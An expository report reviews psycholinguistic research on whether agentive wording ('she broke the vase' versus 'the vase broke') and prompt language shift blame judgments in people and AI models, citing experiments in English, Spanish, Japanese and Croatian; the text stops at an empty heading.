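# Does prompt language change how AI systems assign blame, agency and responsibility?

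## Blame, responsibility and the grammar of accidents

Most languages offer several ways to describe an accident. "She broke the vase" and "the vase broke" can both be true of the same mishap, but readers tend to find more fault after the first kind of wording, as an experiment with two accounts of a restaurant fire showed. Languages also differ in which kind of sentence their speakers tend to use. People bring quarrels, complaints and moral questions to AI systems in many languages, and a system's verdict on who was at fault might depend on the grammar of the story or the language of the person asking.

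A guest reaches for her coat, her elbow catches a vase, and the vase falls and breaks. Her host can report this accident in English in at least four ways.

"She broke the vase" is an agentive description, meaning that the person involved is the subject of a transitive verb. The sentence means that something she did made the vase break. It is true whether she bumped the vase with her elbow or hit it with a hammer. Listeners may infer that she meant to break it or that she was careless, but the sentence leaves both open.

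"The vase broke" is a non-agentive description, with an intransitive verb and no person as its subject. It means only that the vase went from whole to broken, so it would be true whether the cause was a person, a draught or a flaw in the glaze.

Unlike "the vase broke", the agentless passive "the vase was broken" implies that someone broke it. One can therefore say "the vase was broken to get at the key inside", because the implied doer could have had that purpose, but "the vase broke to get at the key inside" makes no sense. "The vase was broken" can also describe a mere condition, as in "the vase was broken when I arrived", and then the suggestion of a doer is weaker. Adding "by her" names the doer, so "the vase was broken by her" asserts the same thing as "she broke the vase" but puts the vase in the foreground.

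In *The Role of Language in Expressing Agentivity in Caused Motion Events*, Park (2022) ranks these forms from most to least agentive: active transitive, passive, intransitive. Park counts both passives as agentive language because both imply that someone acted. This report uses "agentive description" only for the active form, because an experiment that replaces "she broke it" with "it was broken" leaves the doer unnamed, while one that replaces it with "it broke" removes the doer altogether.

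### The same accident in Spanish and Japanese

In English, a child who breaks a vase and says "the vase broke" sounds evasive, as does a politician who says "mistakes were made". In Spanish and Japanese, non-agentive forms are ordinary in the same situation.

| Sentence | Word by word | Nearest English |
|---|---|---|
| *Ella rompió el florero* | she broke the vase | She broke the vase |
| *Se rompió el florero* | SE broke the vase | The vase broke |
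| *Se le rompió el florero* | SE to-her broke the vase | The vase broke on her |
| *Kanojo-ga kabin-o watta* | she-SUBJECT vase-OBJECT broke | She broke the vase |
| *Kabin-ga wareta* | vase-SUBJECT broke | The vase broke |

The Spanish pronoun *se* is used for reflexives ("herself", "itself"), and with verbs like *romper* ("to break") it also marks the intransitive use. Japanese makes this distinction with a pair of related verbs, *waru* (past *watta*) for breaking something and *wareru* (past *wareta*) for something breaking. Japanese speakers also leave out whatever the context supplies. *Kabin-o watta* (vase-OBJECT broke) is a complete sentence whose verb requires a doer, and the listener infers who it was.

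"The vase broke" is a poor translation of the Spanish form with *le*, because the Spanish sentence still includes the guest, as the person to whom the breaking happened. A grammar guide for learners, the University of Texas at Austin's *"No fault" construction*, describes the person in this role as usually an innocent victim and says that the form blames nobody. Fernández Soriano (1999), in *Datives in Constructions with Unaccusative Se*, argues instead that *A Juan se le rompió el coche* (to Juan SE to-him broke the car) presents Juan as responsible for the event, though he did not act directly on the car. Part of her evidence is word order. A Spanish speaker who is asked "what happened?" can naturally answer *A Juan se le ha quemado la comida* (to Juan SE to-him has burned the food), with Juan in the place where a sentence about a deliberate act would put the doer. The two accounts agree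 that the form mentions the person and presents the event as something they did not do deliberately, but they disagree about whether it presents that person as responsible.

The Texas guide warns learners of Spanish that using the plain transitive sentence instead of the "no fault" form can make them sound as if they acted on purpose. Filipović (2021), in *First language versus second language effect on memory for motion events*, contrasts *Juan rompió el vaso* (Juan broke the glass), for an intentional breaking, with *Se le rompió el vaso a Juan* (SE to-him broke the glass to Juan), for an accident. English speakers would use "John broke the glass" for either. A Spanish speaker can cancel the suggestion of purpose by saying *rompió el florero sin querer* (broke the vase without wanting), so it is not a fixed part of the verb's meaning. But a translator who translates "she broke the vase"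 word for word may add a hint of intent that the English didn't have.

Translators can also shift a sentence the other way. Park cites a comparison of English magazine articles with their Korean versions, in which "John was killed in the accident" became *con-un ku sako-lo cwuk-ess-ta* (John-TOPIC that accident-because.of die-PAST-DECLARATIVE), "John died in the accident". This is a normal translation, but it replaces a passive verb of killing with an intransitive verb of dying. Park follows the linguist Yoshihiko Ikegami in calling English a DO-language, whose speakers favour sentences about someone acting, and Japanese and Korean BECOME-languages, whose speakers favour sentences about the event as a whole. All three languages have both kinds of sentence, and the labels describe which kind speakers tend to use more often.

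### From causing to blaming

The guest's elbow moved the vase, so she has causal involvement; that is, she contributed to the outcome, whether or not she is at fault. Responsibility means that she must answer for the broken vase. Blame is a negative judgment of her for what happened, and it can be stronger or weaker depending on her intent, foresight and excuses. Punishment is a penalty that someone imposes on her, such as making her pay for the vase.

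In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) write that responsibility requires more than a causal role, and that blame requires responsibility but does not automatically follow from it. In one of the cases they wrote for testing models, a general orders a practice strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them. The general does not know this, but the platoon leader does and picks that building anyway. The soldier who carries out the strike also knows. All three helped to injure the workers, but they differ in what they knew and how free they were to refuse. Yu and colleagues therefore ask about each person's responsibility and blame separately, with answers from "no" to "high". Most of the models they tested matched the human labels more often on responsibility than on blame, though those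 labels came from two psychology experts rather than a broad public.

Much other research uses the word "responsible" less carefully. It can mean that someone caused an outcome, had a duty, is capable of moral decisions, or deserves blame. The psychologist Bertram Malle reports in *Moral Judgments* (2021) that recent moral psychology has almost entirely abandoned the term as a measure because of this ambiguity. A participant who rates the guest as "highly responsible" for the vase may mean only that her elbow caused the damage.

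*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out a path model in which people reach a judgment of blame through a series of checks, and each answer determines what they ask next. For example, a host who finds a vase broken during a guest's visit first notices that something has violated the norm that guests should not damage the furnishings. He then asks whether a person caused it. If nobody did, he may be sad or angry, but he has no one to blame and the process stops. If the guest did, he asks whether she acted intentionally.

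The next step depends on whether the guest broke the vase on purpose. If she had, the host would consider her reasons, and a good one, such as needing to get the key to a locked fire exit out of the vase, would leave little blame. Since it was an accident, the host asks whether she should have prevented it and whether she could have. On this account, blame for an accident can be substantial if both answers are yes. They would be if she had seen the vase and swung her coat about anyway, but not if she could not have known the vase was behind her.

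The path model suggests fairly exactly where grammar could affect blame. "She broke the vase" identifies who caused the damage. "The vase broke" doesn't, so an observer with no other information may never get to the questions of care and foresight. Neither English sentence indicates whether the act was intentional, but the choice between Spanish *rompió* and *se le rompió* does. An English experiment on agentive wording and a Spanish one on that pair would therefore manipulate different steps in the model. If the reader already knows from the rest of the story exactly who did what, wording has little left to add under the model, and any effect it still had would need another explanation.

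The psychologist Mark Alicke proposed a rival account, in which observers first react to a bad event with a quick negative evaluation and then interpret causation and intent in whatever way supports that reaction. On this view, pointed wording could raise blame without telling the reader anything new. Malle regards the evidence for this order as mostly indirect, because experiments that vary the outcome or the person's character also change what observers infer about the person's mind. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to the account in *Mental states*. If a bad outcome simply drove people towards condemnation, it should affect every kind of moral judgment, but it strongly affects blame and punishment and hardly affects whether people call an act wrong.

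Outcomes affect blame in more than one way. In work that Kupfer and colleagues review, observers judged a person more careless when the harm was severe, and they imposed harsher penalties even after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness. So the price of the vase can change how much the guest is blamed or punished, even if her elbow moved in the same way. A study that compares wordings has to keep such details constant.

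### Which moral question

Researchers studying moral judgment have asked people, and later language models, three quite different questions: which act to choose, whether an act is permissible, and who was at fault.

The trolley problem is the standard source of questions about decisions and norms. A runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. "Would you switch it?" is a question about a decision, and "Is it permissible to switch it?" is a question about a norm. Both concern a deliberate act that nobody has yet performed, but Malle cites studies in which questions about one's own choice produced different patterns of answers from questions about what is right. Questions about fault concern a person and the results of that person's past conduct. Of the three kinds of question, only this one fits an accident. It is odd to ask whether knocking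 over a vase by accident was permissible, because nobody decided to do it.

Small changes in the question can change people's answers a good deal. Malle describes an experiment in which 65% of participants said that switching was permissible. If "morally wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% should have called the switch wrong, but 49% of participants who learned that the person had switched the train did so. Other studies found almost no difference between ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle replies that those studies asked about acts already performed and used rating scales throughout, which may have pushed participants to treat the words as synonyms. That is plausible, but nobody had yet run the full comparison needed to settle it.

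This distinction limits what the existing evidence can show about language models. Much of the work that compares models across languages uses trolley problems and similar dilemmas, so it measures choice and permissibility rather than blame. A model that is more willing to divert the trolley in one language does not necessarily blame a clumsy guest more in that language. The AITA verdict is closer to blame. It is named after the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. But this format still mixes a judgment of the person with a judgment of the act. For example, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) has models decide whether the narrator is "the asshole", but its prompt explains that label as "acted wrongly".

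### Three ways language could matter

The simplest possibility is that wording affects blame within one language. A researcher can test this entirely in English by changing "the vase broke" to "she broke the vase" and checking whether judgments of blame change.

A second possibility is that people who have spent their lives hearing accidents reported without a doer may pay less attention to doers, even when they watch an accident in silence. This effect is hard to isolate because language communities differ in much besides grammar. Groups that describe events similarly can also judge them differently. In *Typological encoding of agency constraints causal event cognition*, Spanish and Basque speakers distinguished intended from unintended events in similar ways when they described them, but rated responsibility differently.

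A language model has no such upbringing, because developers train one network on text in many languages at once, usually with far more English than anything else. The network learns to predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it, so any feature of a prompt that tends to come before a certain kind of text can shift the answer. One such feature is the prompt language, the language the user writes in. A question in Spanish makes Spanish sentences likely, and perhaps also the views on manners, family or fault that are common in Spanish texts. Further training on example answers and ratings then shapes the model's behavior, and developers may do more of it in some languages than in others. The prompt language can therefore affect the answer separately from how the sentences in a case describe the accident.

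Translating a case tends to change both the language and how the event is described. A Spanish translator, for example, can choose between *rompió* ("broke") and *se le rompió* (roughly, "it broke on him or her"). If a model's verdict differs between the English and Spanish versions, the cause may be the language itself or the translator's choice of a verb form that hints at intent. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing at least two wordings in each language.

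Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer. They then predict the answer partly from that reasoning, so the language of the reasoning could affect the verdict separately from the language of the case (the input language). *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* varies the two independently. Its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the case, describes the model as a native speaker of English or Chinese who "thinks exclusively" in that language, while the instructions for the verdict stay the same. But the system prompt assigns an identity as well as a language, so a model might judge differently because it is playing a native Chinese speaker rather than because it is reasoning in Chinese.

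## How agentive wording changes human blame

In the best-known experiments on this question, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010, *How much for a transitive?*) gave people one of two accounts of the same restaurant fire. The accounts used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and differed only in whether they described the mishaps with agentive or non-agentive wording.

### The restaurant fire

Two accounts describe the same accident. Mrs. Smith gets up from dinner and her napkin lands on a candle, starting a fire that spreads to the tablecloth and carpet before the staff put it out. The agentive account has "she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", where the non-agentive account has "her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle". Similarly, "she toppled the candle" becomes "the candle toppled", and "she overturned the table" becomes "the table overturned". Six verbs change in this way.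 Both accounts use "ignited" and "toppled", so harsher vocabulary cannot explain a difference in blame.

At Stanford University, 236 students each read one account in a packet of unrelated surveys. They rated how much Mrs. Smith was to blame, from 1 to 7, and then said how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay. On average, readers of the agentive account rated her blame at 4.83 and said she should pay $935, while readers of the non-agentive account rated it at 4.01 and said she should pay $689.

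Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread within a group. Here *d* was 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for payment, both medium-sized effects by convention. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the agentive account would blame Mrs. Smith more than a randomly chosen reader of the other account about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording had no effect.

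To check whether the larger payments simply followed from the greater blame, Fausey and Boroditsky gave the same accounts to 179 other students and added that an independent panel had already scored Mrs. Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. These students answered only the question about payment. Readers of the agentive account still asked for more, $731 against $578. The panel's score had a much larger effect than the grammar, with students asking for $426 on average after a low score and $974 after a high one.

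Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording can affect a penalty directly, even after someone else has decided how much a person is to blame. If so, it could influence sentencing as well as verdicts. But the students were only told the panel's blame score, and they may not have agreed with it. A student who read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" could have thought a score of 4 was too low and made her pay more. The experimenters did not ask these students for their own blame ratings, so the students may still have charged her the extra $153 because they blamed her more.

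### A famous accident on video

Readers of the fire story had only the text to judge from. For their third experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky chose an event that almost everyone in their sample had heard of and about two thirds had already seen. At the 2004 Super Bowl, a dance move by the singer Justin Timberlake ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on national television. In his apology, Timberlake called it a "wardrobe malfunction".

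The 589 participants, recruited online, read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some only read the account, while others also watched the last six seconds of the performance before or after reading it. All then divided 100% of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance.

Participants assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame after the agentive account and 30% after the non-agentive one. They assigned chance 34% and 43%, respectively, and Jackson about 27% in both cases. The agentive wording therefore shifted blame from chance to Timberlake, the grammatical subject.

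Participants also said how large a fine Timberlake should have paid. They knew that the US broadcasting regulator had tried to fine the television network CBS $550,000 and that a court had dismissed the fine. Including answers of zero, the average was $88,818 among participants who read the agentive account, 53% higher than the $57,989 average among those who read the non-agentive one. Readers of the agentive account were more likely to fine him at all (46.7% against 38.5%), and those who did fine him asked for about 26% more.

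The effect of wording appeared with and without the video, and it remained when Fausey and Boroditsky analysed only the people who had watched. Having seen the clip before the experiment made no difference either. This fits poorly with the path model of blame, under which wording should have little effect once an observer knows who did what.

However, each combination of wording and viewing condition had only about 84 to 116 people. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the video could have halved the wording's effect on blame without the statistical test detecting it. Six seconds of dancing also cannot establish what Timberlake meant to do. "In this final dance move, he unfastened a snap" sounds like planned choreography, while "a snap unfastened" sounds like a faulty costume, so viewers could have learned something from the text that the video had not told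 them.

### Replications in English and Croatian

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated both fire experiments with the original materials and non-student American adults. To preregister the study, they published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data, so they could not pick whichever analysis came out best. The original results held up well.

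*Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a University of Zagreb master's thesis on agentive wording and blame, gives the American effects as *d* = 0.58 for blame and 0.47 for payment. The version with the panel also produced an effect, close in size to the original. Unlike the Stanford experiments, the replication checked how active a part readers thought Mrs. Smith had played in the fire, and American readers said it was more active after the agentive account.

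The wording affected Croatian students much less than American students. Croatian has a similar pair of forms, *zapalila je salvetu* ("she ignited the napkin") and *zapalila se salveta* ("the napkin ignited"), the second using *se* much as Spanish does. The agentive account raised the students' blame ratings by *d* = 0.18, about a third of the American effect, and had no reliable effect on the payment. In the version with the panel, it had no effect on the payment either. Students in that version also did not rate Mrs. Smith's role as more active after the agentive account, so they may not have registered the change of verbs.

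Posavec reports that Tonković and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why the effects were weaker among Croatian students. The students may be less familiar with candlelit restaurants and so have little idea what they charge. Croatians may also feel that a guest should not have to pay for an accident, even if the guest is to blame. That would explain the missing effect on payment, but not the smaller effect on blame. Unlike the American adults, the Croatian students were not paid to take part, so they may have read less carefully.

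Posavec then tested 13 new accident stories on 462 Croatian speakers aged 18 to 30. In one, a man loses control of a drone and a cyclist falls. In another, a red shirt ends up in a white wash. Everyone read all 13 stories, with the wording of each story randomly assigned for each person. Agentive wording raised blame in four of the 13 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, with effects between 0.18 and 0.31. Only the effect in the drone story passed the stricter threshold Posavec calculated to account for running 26 tests. Wording had no significant effect on financial or other punishment in any story.

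| Experiment | Readers | Effect on blame (*d*) | Effect on payment or punishment (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky, fire | US students | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Tonković and colleagues, fire, English | US adults | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Tonković and colleagues, fire, Croatian | Croatian students | 0.18 | no reliable effect |
| Posavec, 13 new accidents, Croatian | Croatian speakers aged 18 to 30 | −0.12 to 0.31, average 0.06 | no reliable effect |

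The simple mean of the 13 published values is 0.06, which is close to zero. Even in the drone story, the effect may not come from the intransitive verb alone. In the non-agentive version, the drone heads for the cyclist and crashes into the bicycle, so a moving machine replaces the man flying it as the grammatical subject. Posavec suggests that this shifts the apparent cause more effectively than "the candle toppled" can.

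The thesis has obvious weaknesses. Almost 38% of the people who opened the questionnaire did not finish it. The social media posts that recruited participants mentioned blame and punishment, and answering the same two questions 13 times probably made people think harder about them. But repetition cannot explain the result for a story about a freezer, because everyone read it first. That story had six altered verbs, like the original fire story, and its agentive version drew slightly less blame than the non-agentive one (*d* = −0.07).

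The effect may be weaker in Croatian, or the restaurant fire story may be unusually likely to produce it. Posavec recommends running the 13 new stories in English, which would help to decide between these explanations. Until someone does, the English evidence on accidents relies heavily on two incidents, the restaurant fire and a halftime show. Posavec also describes an experiment by Birk and Kausel (2016) that lends it some support, about a manager's mistake that led to unfair bonuses. People who read an agentive account of the mistake found the manager's conduct less fair and said they were more likely to file a complaint.

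Not much is known about how Croatian speakers usually describe events either. Without data to settle the question, Posavec guesses at one point that they mostly favour agentive descriptions, as English speakers do, and at another that they are closer to Spanish and Japanese speakers.

### When speakers choose their own words

In these experiments, participants read a randomly assigned account. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own wording, and they may base that choice on what they already think of the person involved.

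Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which cover 197,745 trials between 1674 and 1913. Trials with "broke it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, compared with 70% for trials with "it broke". The gap was wider between "burned it" (77%) and "it burned" (57%). When the charge was killing, the figures were 65% for "killed" and 56% for "died".

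As Fausey and Boroditsky point out, these figures cannot establish that the wording influenced the juries. People may have said "he broke it" more often when he clearly had. The speaker also matters, because a defendant with an innocent explanation would say "it broke", and if the explanation was true, the jury had good reason to acquit regardless of the verb.

Experimental evidence suggests that moral judgment influences the choice of verb. In *Kill or die*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues (2017) asked people to describe different versions of the trolley problem. For direct harm, people chose a single causative verb, as in "Adam killed the man". For indirect harm, they preferred "Adam caused the man to die". The experimenters varied whether the victim was a person or an animal and whether the act saved people or objects, to separate moral judgment from physical causation. They conclude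 that moral judgments affect how direct and intended people portray an act to be, which in turn shapes the verb they use. The same basic pattern appeared when people described the events freely.

In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023) showed participants a video in which a person caused damage on purpose, caused it by accident or was only a bystander. Participants described what had happened, said whether it was intentional and decided how much the person should pay. People who thought the damage was intentional used more agentive descriptions, and people who used agentive descriptions asked for higher payments.

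The publication is a one-paragraph conference abstract without a sample size or effect sizes, so the strength of the link is unknown. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone who believes that a person smashed a vase on purpose could say "she smashed it" and charge her more because of that belief, even if the wording has no effect on the charge. To test whether choosing the words makes people harsher, an experimenter would have to change how participants describe an event without changing what they believe about it.

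### Picturing the event or reading the writer

In 2008, people who objected to the title of a California ballot measure, "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", asked a court to change it. The judge refused, writing that "There is nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". Whether the judge was right depends partly on why agentive wording raises blame. Psychologists offer two main explanations.

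One explanation is construal, the idea that grammar changes how readers picture an event. "She toppled the candle" makes Mrs. Smith the starting point of the event, while "the candle toppled" puts the candle at the centre. On this view, readers blame whoever they picture as the source of the trouble. Fausey and Boroditsky favour this explanation, though they acknowledge the alternative. They also cite earlier work in which agentive language made people more likely to remember who had done something. That fits the construal account, although remembering who did something is different from blaming them.

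The alternative is that readers treat the wording as evidence. A writer who chose "she toppled the candle" over "the candle toppled" presumably thinks that Mrs. Smith did it, and a reader who trusts the writer has some reason to think so too. Linguists call this pragmatic inference, which means working out what people mean from their choice of words. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on wording and judgment, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) defend the general view that such effects are often sensible responses to messages that carry different information.

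Like the sentences about the vase, the two accounts of the fire differ in literal meaning, since "the candle toppled" would be true even if the table had wobbled. Readers of the non-agentive account had slightly weaker evidence against her, so it was reasonable for them to blame her a little less. The check by Tonković and colleagues does not distinguish between the explanations, since readers might rate her role as more active either because they pictured it that way or because the text gave them better grounds to think so.

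In De Freitas's study, people's verbs reflected their moral judgments, which suggests that inferring a speaker's judgment from their verbs will often be correct. The inference goes wrong when the words are not the speaker's own. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a police case from Northern California in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said *se me cayó*, roughly "it happened to me that she fell", but the interpreter said "I dropped her". According to Posavec, the officer took this as an admission of guilt. The officer's inference was reasonable given the English wording.

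One way to tell the explanations apart is to give readers the facts from another source. Flusberg and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment about a basketball player's free throws. People who knew little about the sport thought more of the player if they read that he made 60% of them than if they read that he missed 40%. Fans showed no such difference, because they already knew that 60% was a poor record and did not need the wording as a clue.

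If readers of the Super Bowl accounts were only looking for clues about what happened, the video should have reduced the effect of the wording, as the fans' knowledge did. It did not noticeably do so, which supports construal. But the small groups and the open question of Timberlake's intent weaken this evidence. Viewers could also have taken the text as the conclusion of someone who knew more than they did.

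Research on the word "victim" gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the video. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 2,941 people. Participants read invented news reports about alleged assaults or a police shooting. Depending on the version, the report called the accuser or the person shot the victim, gave that label to the accused or the police officer, or didn't use it. People tended to give more support to whoever was called the victim, even in the shooting, where the report left no dispute about what had happened. A label can evidently influence readers who already have the facts, perhaps because they learn from it how someone else judges the case. If wording still affects blame after people watch the video, the effect could arise in the same way.

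Flusberg and colleagues (2026) also asked participants to copy out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only people who picked out the victim language showed a robust effect, as one would expect if readers notice the label, take it as relevant and adjust their opinions. But people picked the passage after giving their opinions, and those the label had swayed would be more likely to pick it. The researchers themselves call the measure an indirect marker. "Victim" is also a much more obvious signal than an intransitive verb, and few readers of the fire story would probably cite "toppled" as the word that changed their minds.

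In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the inference account on a grammatical difference. The sentence "girls do just as well as boys at math" makes boys the standard, and swapping the two groups makes girls the standard. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that used one of the two orders, then said which group was naturally better at math.

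Holmes and colleagues also tested how well people could interpret such sentences, using two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans. Participants had to work out which order a journalist with a given prejudice would put the groups in, or which prejudice a given order implied. People who named the group in the standard-setting position as better at maths got 80% of these questions right on average, compared with 70% for the others (*d* = 0.35), so those who were influenced by the wording also tended to be better at spotting what it implied. This relationship held when Holmes and colleagues controlled for other social and reasoning abilities, and it also appeared with groups that have no reputation for maths.

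But people could also notice an implication and reject it. Participants who cited the comparison as influential were less swayed by the order than those who did not, at least when the sentences were about girls and boys. The opposite happened with "victim", where the people who cited the wording were the ones it swayed. So the effect of wording depends on whether readers accept what it implies, as well as on whether they notice it.

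Posavec reports that in Wang and McGlone (2019), readers of an agentive apology thought the conduct less harmful and less intentional, and thought the speaker was taking more responsibility and felt more regret. If agentive wording only made the speaker look more like the cause, it should have made the apology backfire. Readers seem to have also considered why the speaker, who was the person at fault, chose those words. Posavec groups this study with research on the passive, though, so it may not be a clean comparison of "I broke it" with "it broke".

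On balance, inference explains a wider range of these results than construal does, including cases where wording has no effect or the opposite effect. But most of that evidence concerns other kinds of wording, and the one experiment that showed people a video of the accident somewhat favors construal. Both processes could well operate in the same reader.

For a more direct test, an experimenter could tell readers that a coin toss had decided the wording. Provided that both accounts state plainly who did what, the agentive wording should then affect blame much less if readers are drawing conclusions about the writer, but about as much as before if it changes how they picture the event. An experimenter could also attribute the account to different people. Readers can infer more from "She toppled the candle" when it comes from Mrs. Smith's friend than when it comes from the restaurant's lawyer,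 because the lawyer would choose that wording anyway.

If readers infer the writer's view from the choice of wording, the effect should also depend on which wording is usual in the language. If English speakers usually say "she broke it" even about accidents, readers can infer little from that sentence and more from "it broke". Agentive wording might then barely change blame, while non-agentive wording lowers it. In a language whose speakers usually say "it broke", the agentive sentence would stand out and raise blame. Fausey and Boroditsky compared only two accounts of each event, with no neutral version, so their results cannot show whether agentive wording raised blame or non-agentive wording lowered it.

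The same tests also work on language models. A model might blame Mrs. Smith more after the agentive account without picturing a restaurant or considering the writer's motives. Agentive verbs may often come before condemnation in its training text, as "broke it" came before guilty verdicts somewhat more often at the Old Bailey, and that association could be enough to shift its answer. To help tell these possibilities apart, researchers could add a sentence saying that a coin toss decided the wording, or that the account comes from the restaurant's lawyer. A model that considers the writer's reasons should then give the verb less weight, while one that relies only on the association should still blame Mrs. Smith more.

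## Whether speakers of different languages remember and blame differently

Speakers of some languages are more likely than speakers of others to describe an accident without saying who did it. *Constructing agency* (Fausey, 2010) argues from studies of English, Spanish and Japanese speakers that such habits affect who people think did something, whom they remember, and how much they blame and punish.

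The argument is that Spanish and Japanese speakers more often leave the doer out when they describe an accident, so they get less practice at attending to the person involved, and then remember that person less well and blame them less. Any of these claims could be true while the next one is false. A Spanish speaker might say "the vase broke" and still remember which guest's elbow hit it, or might forget which guest it was and still make her pay once someone points her out. There is fairly good evidence that descriptions differ, mixed evidence on memory and little evidence on blame.

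### Describing the same accident

In *The role of language in eye-witness memory*, Fausey, Long and Boroditsky (2009) showed silent videos of men handling everyday objects to students at Stanford and at universities in Tokyo. The researchers had filmed each of 16 events twice, once as a deliberate act and once as an accident. In one deliberate version, a man picks up a pencil, snaps it in half and looks satisfied. In the accidental version, the pencil snaps while he is writing and he throws up his hands in surprise. Each student saw eight deliberate acts and eight accidents, and later answered the question "What happened?"

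Both groups described almost all the deliberate acts agentively, with sentences like "he broke the pencil". For accidents, the median Stanford student did so for six of the eight videos (75%) and the median Tokyo student for five (62.5%).

The team then gave the description task to new participants, 58 English speakers online and 22 Japanese speakers in Tokyo, and found a wider gap. Both groups described deliberate acts agentively 97% of the time, but English speakers described accidents agentively 69% of the time and Japanese speakers 52% (*d* = 0.88, a large effect by convention).

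The Stanford and Tokyo students also tended to use agentive sentences for the same accidents. The correlation between the two groups across the 16 events was 0.82, where 1 would mean they ranked the events identically. For example, both groups used agentive sentences more often for a cracked egg than for a broken pencil.

A non-agentive description can still mention the person. Fausey and colleagues counted "A guy was writing and his pencil broke" as non-agentive because it doesn't say that anyone broke the pencil. But the sentence begins with the man, so whoever wrote it had plainly noticed him. How people describe an event is therefore weaker evidence of what they attended to than the contrast between "he broke the pencil" and "the pencil broke" suggests.

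Another research group found a related contrast in the Causality Across Languages project, which Bohnemeyer's *Agentivity* summarises. At least 12 speakers of each of nine languages watched everyday causal events and rated ready-made descriptions of them instead of producing their own. English speakers rejected compact descriptions, which use a single causative verb like "break", when another person or event came between the cause and the result. Japanese speakers accepted compact descriptions in those cases, but tended to reject them when the cause was an accidental act or a natural force. The Japanese speakers therefore seem to find compact causative sentences more suitable for deliberate acts than for accidents.

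For Spanish, the size of the difference varies widely between studies. Fausey and Boroditsky found that Stanford students described accidents agentively (the equivalent of "he broke it") 79.2% of the time, and students at the Universidad de Chile 62.5%. The linguist Mark Liberman examines their experiment in Language Log's *Never mind the conclusions, what's the evidence?* (2010). Filipović, using different videos, found that 20 students in Zaragoza described every accident with a *se* construction. Native speakers of both languages had judged the events in her videos to be clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Still, the Chilean figure is hard to reconcile with her view that Spanish speakers reserve the plain transitive sentence for deliberate acts.

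### Remembering who did it

The memory experiments used videos of the same kind. Participants watched two men in different-coloured shirts perform 16 events between them, half deliberately and half by accident, and then counted to ten. Next they saw a third man perform one of the events and had to pick which of the first two "did it the first time". Guessing would be right half the time. Nobody described the videos until after the memory test, so any effect of language had to come from habit or inner speech.

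| Participants | Language | Correct for deliberate acts | Correct for accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 students, Stanford | English | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| 87 students, Universidad de Chile | Spanish | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| 38 students, University of California, Merced | English and Spanish | 75.9% | 68.8% |
| 62 students, Stanford | English | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| 70 students, Tokyo | Japanese | 70.4% | 66.1% |

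The first three rows come from the English–Spanish experiment and the last two from the English–Japanese one, where the researchers excluded 11 of the 132 participants from the analysis. In both experiments, English speakers were better at remembering who had caused accidents, but the groups did not differ reliably in remembering who had acted deliberately.

The gap between the English and Japanese speakers in memory for accidents was seven percentage points, or about half a video out of eight per person. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.028 for this gap. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. But they counted only differences in the direction they had predicted, which halves the p-value. The more common two-sided test gives about 0.056, just above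 the threshold. A comparison of how much each group's memory differed between deliberate acts and accidents bears more directly on the argument, and it is still significant on the two-sided test, at about 0.04.

The 2009 report and a longer 2010 report appear to describe the same 70 Japanese students, so they count as one test of Japanese speakers.

The researchers point out that differences in manners could also produce these results without any effect from grammar. If people in one society learn not to stare at someone who has just had an embarrassing mishap, they will remember that person less well. They may also avoid mentioning the person afterwards, so the habit of looking away could cause the grammatical habit.

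Fausey and Boroditsky tested whether language can change memory by priming 60 English speakers with 24 sentences before the memory test. One group heard only agentive sentences, such as "She burned the toast", and the other heard only non-agentive ones, such as "The toast burned". After each sentence, participants clicked on the matching picture, which showed burned toast for both versions. None of the verbs fitted the events in the videos. Those who had heard agentive sentences later identified the right man 78.1% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the others. A later report gives almost identical scores, again from 60 people, and may include some of the same participants.

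So a few minutes of one kind of sentence can probably shift attention towards or away from people. But in this experiment the shift applied to deliberate acts as well as accidents, whereas the language groups differed only on accidents. If Spanish and Japanese speakers paid less attention to people just because they heard fewer agentive sentences overall, they should have done worse on the deliberate acts too. The results fit better with the idea that viewers silently describe each event as they watch. A Spanish speaker would then think "he popped the balloon" when the act is deliberate and "the balloon popped" when it is an accident. The priming experiment did not test this explanation.

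### Liberman's critique

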